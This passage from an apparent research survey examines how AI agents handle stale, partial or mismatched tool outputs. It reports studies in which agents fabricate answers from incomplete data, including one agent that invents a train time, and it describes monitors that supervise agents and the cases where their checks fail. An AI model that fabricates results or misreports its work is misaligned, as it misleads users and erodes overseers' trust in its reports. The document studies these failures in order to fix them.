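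The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which an agent used contrary evidence and recovered. These figures therefore don't show how often agents ignore such evidence in general. Claude made all the annotations, and the researchers haven't yet compared them with human ones.

Which label is more useful depends on what the evaluator wants to fix. A developer who wants fewer wrong searches needs to know which search argument was wrong first, but one who wants the agent to catch its mistakes needs to know when it could first have noticed the problem and why it didn't search again. Evaluators can record both instead of choosing a single cause. The choice makes little difference for a stale fare, because the agent's first error is its failure to check again.

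### How far to trust a model judge

A model's low score may partly reflect disagreement among people. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. These shares imply that a second expert also marked only about 48% of the steps that the first had marked, so a model that copied one expert perfectly would seem wrong to another about half the time.

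The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of a good run. One might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the experts' choices. But some of the better result must come from the test being easier, because extra guesses and extra accepted answers each make a match more likely.

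People are less likely to disagree about a mismatched date than about a choice of strategy. Two people who compare "14 March" with "4 March" should reach the same conclusion, and a program can often make the comparison without a model. The low scores on Who&When may therefore understate how well evaluators can locate this kind of error.

Judges can also be more reliable when they clear a message than when they flag one. Li and colleagues had two models check 19,390 messages from ThinkingBox's simulated users for statements that went beyond what the user was supposed to know. The models debated the cases they disagreed on and flagged 6.3% of the messages. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged messages and 60 cleared ones. Both agreed with all 60 clearances, but one confirmed only 32 of the flags and the other only 30. If about half of all flags were wrong, the true rate was closer to 3%.

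Other judges are too lenient. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested models that decide whether a run failed because of the agent or because of a defective task. The best one, GPT-5.2 Codex with the ability to run code and tests, scored 0.833 for agreement with people, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Weaker models too often blamed the task and made up plausible defenses of the agent. A similar judge might excuse the flight agent because the tool's output had no date, even though the agent had entered the wrong date.

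The same judge can pass too many runs with one underlying model and too few with another. WebJudge passed 71.8% of Operator's runs when it used GPT-4o and 58.3% when it used o4-mini, while people passed 61.3%. Before relying on a judge, evaluators should have people review samples of both the runs it passed and the runs it failed. Reviewing only the failed runs would reveal which ones the judge had wrongly failed, but not the mismatched searches it had missed.

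## Tests of remedies

A developer could fix the flight agent's error in the model, in the program that runs the model, or in the search tool. The model can read everything in its context but may miss the wrong date. The program has the same text, and it can also track the time, compare dates exactly and call a second model. The tool has access to the conditions it applied and the time it read its data, but it never receives the user's question.

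Preference training taught small models to take elapsed time into account, while instructions to verify search results helped only a little. Researchers have also tested training models on a wide range of faults, adding programs that supervise an agent, and changing what a tool returns when it fails.

### Training on varied faults

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 22 kinds of fault from public bug reports and published studies, and tested 21 models on 199 tasks. In six of the 22, the model's first tool call returns an error message, such as a timeout or a rejected login. These errors lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average. Misleading tool names and descriptions lowered it by about 40 points, and typos and rewording lowered it by less than 5. Larger models weren't reliably less affected. With the error messages, accuracy fell by 37.7 points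 for Qwen3-32B and 29.3 points for Qwen3-8B.

The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with altered requests, tool lists and tool descriptions, but no error messages. Error messages lowered this model's performance by 23.1 points, about 27% less than the 31.5-point drop for the same model trained on unaltered tasks.

The improvement seems to have come from persistence. Failures in which the model made no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures with a wrong second call rose from 428 to about 462. The scoring also favors persistence, because a model gets full credit for repeating the right call even after a message that its credentials are invalid, though a real service would reject that call again.

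None of the six faults is silent, so we can learn little from these results about stale or mismatched outputs. Zhou and colleagues cite a bug report about a tool that returns an old snapshot of its data, and list this as a fault to add in a future version, but they haven't tested it. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) did alter the contents of tool outputs. Across seven models, this did more damage than altering the tool descriptions, the user's request or the running of the tool.

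### What agents do with partial data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compared silent faults with explicit errors. Its 30 tasks used real files, databases, a local web server and a command line. In each run, the software made one chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways. Three were temporary, so each retry had a 50% chance of working. The other six were permanent, so the agent had to find another route to the answer or report that the data were unavailable.

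The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 across 2,100 runs with an assigned fault. A judging model compared each final answer with the true one. It labeled an answer "fabricated" if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and "honest failure" if the agent gave no result or said it couldn't get one.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
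|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command failed | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| All faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

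"Fabricated" covers answers based on incomplete data as well as invented ones. In one task, a file read returned only half the rows, and an agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. Its sum was right for the rows it had, much as the €96 fare was right for 4 March.

The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the danger of partial data, because it counts all 324 runs assigned that fault. The fault changed a tool output in only 223 of them. If all of the roughly 124 fabricated answers came from those 223 runs, the rate among them would be about 56%.

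Agents rarely questioned damaged data. In 554 of 609 runs where a tool's output was partial or malformed, they repeated the call at most once. The same call would have returned damaged data again, but another tool might have returned intact data.

When agents had to act without writing out their reasoning, fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value reduced fabrication to 13.7%. This instruction didn't help with partial data, where the rate went from 38% to 40%, presumably because an agent that adds up half a file has no indication that anything is missing.

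### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor around the agent. Once an error has appeared in the trajectory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews every step and can send the agent instructions up to five times. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor makes up to four checks:

1. Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs, and objects if none of them appears there.
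2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
3. For sums, averages and counts, code repeats the calculation from the rows that the agent retrieved.
4. In the remaining cases, a model checks whether the agent has answered a different question.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection. An earlier version only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. That version raised 118 objections, including 46 to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

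The final version raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. For one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, fabricated answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

Supervising the steps took an average of 6.4 model calls per run, in addition to the agent's own 11 steps. That is about 60 extra calls for each additional correct answer, all to a stronger model than the one the agents used.

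The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs, because there was no error message to trigger it. If an agent adds up half the rows, repeating the sum from the same rows gives the same wrong total.

The flight agent's answer would probably pass for the same reason. The €96 fare appears in a tool output, it is the lowest on the list, and the answer addresses the user's question about 14 March. The monitor would also need to compare the date in the question with the date in the search.

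### Working backward from a failed plan

An agent that has finished a bad plan may need to redo only part of it. Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOT*, describe a system that traces a failure back to the earliest step that the evidence doesn't support. It keeps the steps before that point and redoes the rest. It also prompts the agent at set times:

- Before the first tool call, the agent lists the information it needs and how it will get it.
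- After every three rounds of calls, it says whether the results were what it expected.
- After a failed call, it explains the failure and tries a different approach, up to three times per task.
- Before answering, it checks its answer against each of the user's requirements.

In one test, a user wanted a two-day trip from Hangzhou to Shaoxing, with a train leaving between 6 and 7 am and a visit to the Keyan Scenic Area. The train search returned a truncated list with a single departure, at 16:30. The agent invented a 06:40 train instead of searching again. Its plan had the user arriving at Keyan at 17:35, after the 17:00 closing time, and allowed 50 minutes for a visit that takes at least two and a half hours.

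PIVOT traced the failure to the train search. The agent then made eight new tool calls, including another search for trains, and rebuilt both days. Its score rose from 0.188 to 0.875 out of 1. The published account doesn't explain why a 06:40 train would lead to such a late arrival, so the causes are less certain than the improvement.

The agent also learned from the benchmark's own grading program which requirements the plan had failed, though not how to meet them. It wouldn't have this help in ordinary use. Another case with the same help is closer to the flight example. The user needed a return flight arriving between 14:00 and 18:00, and the agent accepted one arriving at 21:40 without looking at alternatives. It then made three new calls, found a suitable flight and filled other gaps in the plan.

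With Claude Opus 4.6, the average score for travel plans rose from 86.0 to 89.3 when the agent judged its own work, and to 96.2 with the grader's feedback. The agent solved 50.8% of shopping tasks alone, 55.8% with self-judged PIVOT and 98.3% with feedback. The model could fix nearly all of the shopping failures once it knew which requirement it had missed, so detecting the failures seems to have been harder than fixing them.

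PIVOT's final check against the user's requirements mattered most. Across five models, the average travel score was 53.1 without PIVOT and 63.8 with the self-judged version. With only the other three stages, it was 50.5, slightly worse than with no remedy. Giving models a larger reasoning budget didn't consistently help. They did nearly all of that reasoning at the start and almost none while writing the final plan.

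A new search isn't always the right fix. The researchers examined 112 failed travel plans and found 27 with a value that conflicted with the user's request or a tool output. In all 27, the agent had already retrieved the correct value but wrote a wrong one into the plan. PIVOT helped less on a separate set of open-ended research questions because the evidence was often missing, and repeating a search with the same tools returned the same results.

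PIVOT used about a quarter as many extra tokens per solved case as either of two other repair methods, 345,000 fewer than one and 320,000 fewer than the other. Those figures imply that PIVOT adds roughly 100,000 tokens to each case it solves. They don't include the tokens it uses on cases it fails to solve.

### Marking conclusions that depend on an old fact

An agent that corrects a search may still keep conclusions it drew from the old results. If the flight changes, for example, the airport transfer may have to change too. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, keep a graph of which stored records support or feed into others. When new evidence arrives, a language model selects the records that the evidence directly replaces. Ordinary code then follows the links to everything that depends on those records.

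In the researchers' example, an agent learns that a hotel has sold out for 10 January. PACMI marks the old availability record as superseded, the claim it supported as needing verification, and the decision that used the claim as historical only. It deletes nothing, because the user may later ask what the agent used to believe. A similar record that doesn't depend on the old one stays active. CUPMem instead searches by category for facts that the change might affect, so it must judge each one it finds.

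Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each, and it gave more correct answers than any method they compared it with. Wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 when they turned off the step that follows the links, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The test was also easy for this design because the researchers supplied the links and every case had the same chain of three records. An agent would have to work out the links itself. It could infer some of them from its trajectory, such as when it copies an arrival time from one tool output into the arguments of the next call.

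PACMI doesn't search for anything itself and acts only when new evidence arrives, so it wouldn't respond if an airline raised a fare without notice.

### Old and new facts in the same context

After a successful second search, the first list of fares is still in the context. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested how much an outdated fact harms a model's answers when the current fact is also in the context. They gave two models four numbered statements and a question, and told the models that a higher number meant a newer fact. In one condition, the statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements.

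Both models answered 74 questions correctly without the outdated fact. With it, accuracy on those questions fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where an answer changed from right to wrong, the model had chosen the outdated fact.

Age may not be the only cause, because many of the "new" facts were deliberately false, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the "old" ones matched what the models had learned in training. A model has not learned next month's fares in training, so the effect could be smaller when it searches for fares.

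A program can take the choice away from the model. In *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) had GPT-4o-mini list every stored fact that matched a question, along with its version number. Ordinary code then picked the highest number. An earlier title of the paper was *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, but the results suggest that the code itself did only a small part of the work:

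| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% |
| The model lists the matching facts, then picks the newest | 76.0% |
| The model lists the matching facts, then code picks the newest | 78.0% |

Most of the gain came from making the model list the candidates first, though the direct method also used a different prompt and more random sampling. On a second benchmark, which has dated chat sessions instead of numbered facts, the method with code got 26 of 45 questions right, and answering directly got 29. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign of a benefit from the method with code.

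Choosing the newest record also fails when two records are about different things. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns against a single newest-wins rule because some facts that seem to conflict are each valid in their own context. If an agent searches for an outbound flight on 14 March and then a return flight on the 21st, a newest-wins rule could discard the outbound fares. The program should first group results by their conditions, as a cache key does, and then choose the newest in each group.

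Recording how a new check settled a conflict also helps. In *MoM* (2026), two reports gave different locations for an object, and a later check showed which was right. A system that stored this resolution answered 97.9% of questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for one that kept only the raw reports.

### Fetch times and echoed conditions

A tool could make a mismatch easier to see by repeating the search conditions in its output. The flight tool might put "Lisbon to Vienna, 4 March, fares read at 09:12 UTC" above its list. The wrong date would appear next to the fares and stay there if the agent reread the list an hour later or passed it to another agent. The timestamp would also help the agent judge whether the fares were stale.

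No study seems to have tested such labels directly. The closest evidence comes from Kaynar and colleagues, who made the same tool calls return partial data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data were unavailable. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with empty results and 16.0% with the message. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the message, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

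Their study therefore includes a fix for partial data in each of the three places:

| Where the fix goes | Change | Fabricated answers with partial data |
|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | Tell the agent never to make up a value | 38% → 40% |
| Program | Add the monitor | 38.3% → 32.1% |
| Tool | Report the data as unavailable | 35.2% → 16.0% |

The change to the tool had the largest effect and needed no extra model calls, though the comparison is inexact because the last row comes from a separate experiment. The tool change also withholds data that might be useful, and it works only if the tool can tell that its result is incomplete. Labeling the data as partial would avoid withholding it, but the researchers didn't test this.

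A tool should label its results with the conditions it applied, which may differ from the ones it received. One bug report collected by Zhou and colleagues concerns a filter that silently returned all records, and another concerns a tool for one-stop flights that was described as finding direct ones. If these tools labelled their results with the agent's request, the labels would be falsely reassuring. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, also includes features that exist on a tool's website but not in the interface that agents use, so a tool should also report when it can't apply a condition.

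The fetch time should record when the tool read the original source. If a tool returns a stored copy and stamps it with the current time, an old page looks new. A count of the total results would also help when results are truncated. The Hangzhou agent might have searched again if the tool had reported that it was showing one train out of many.

Labels alone may not be enough to stop agents from using stale or mismatched results. Timestamps helped most models only a little in TicToc, and the models in Poikarayil and colleagues' test chose outdated facts despite visible version numbers. Explicitly stating that an appointment had passed worked much better. A flight tool can't provide that kind of statement, because it has no access to the date the user wants.

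The surrounding program could compare the date on the tool's label with the user's date and add a note such as "These fares are for 4 March, but the user asked about 14 March." To do this, it needs an up-to-date list of the user's conditions. A form can supply that list exactly, but in a conversation a model usually has to extract it and may miss a change of plan.

### Extra calls, delay and false alarms

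Training adds no calls when the agent answers, and a label adds only a few words to each output. Comparing two dates in code takes almost no time. Remedies that call a model again are slow, particularly when the agent has to wait for each reply before continuing. Systems can limit this delay by using code first. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) describes a memory system that settles simple conflicts between facts with code and calls a model only for ambiguous ones.

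False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a check is fairly accurate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers use a mismatched result, and a check flags 18 of them along with 5% of the other 980. Of its 67 alarms, 49 are false.

Whether that matters depends on what an alarm does. If it only triggers a new search, at half a cent each, the 67 searches cost about 34 cents. If they correct all 18 errors, and each wrong answer would have cost a dollar, they save $18, far more than they cost. Most users would wait no longer, and those whose answers the check flagged would wait an extra second or two.

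The check can do more harm than good if an alarm makes the agent rewrite its answer. Zhang and colleagues examined another repair method, SE-Agent, which reviews an agent's work and proposes corrections. With Claude Opus 4.6, 40 of SE-Agent's 95 mistaken corrections lowered the score. If false alarms in the example spoiled right answers at that rate, the check would spoil about 21 right answers and fix at most 18 wrong ones.

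This problem grows as agents improve, because there are fewer real errors to find. The share of SE-Agent's corrections that addressed a real error fell from 99% with the weakest model to 49% with the strongest. A developer who upgrades the agent's model should therefore retest the check, even if the check hasn't changed.
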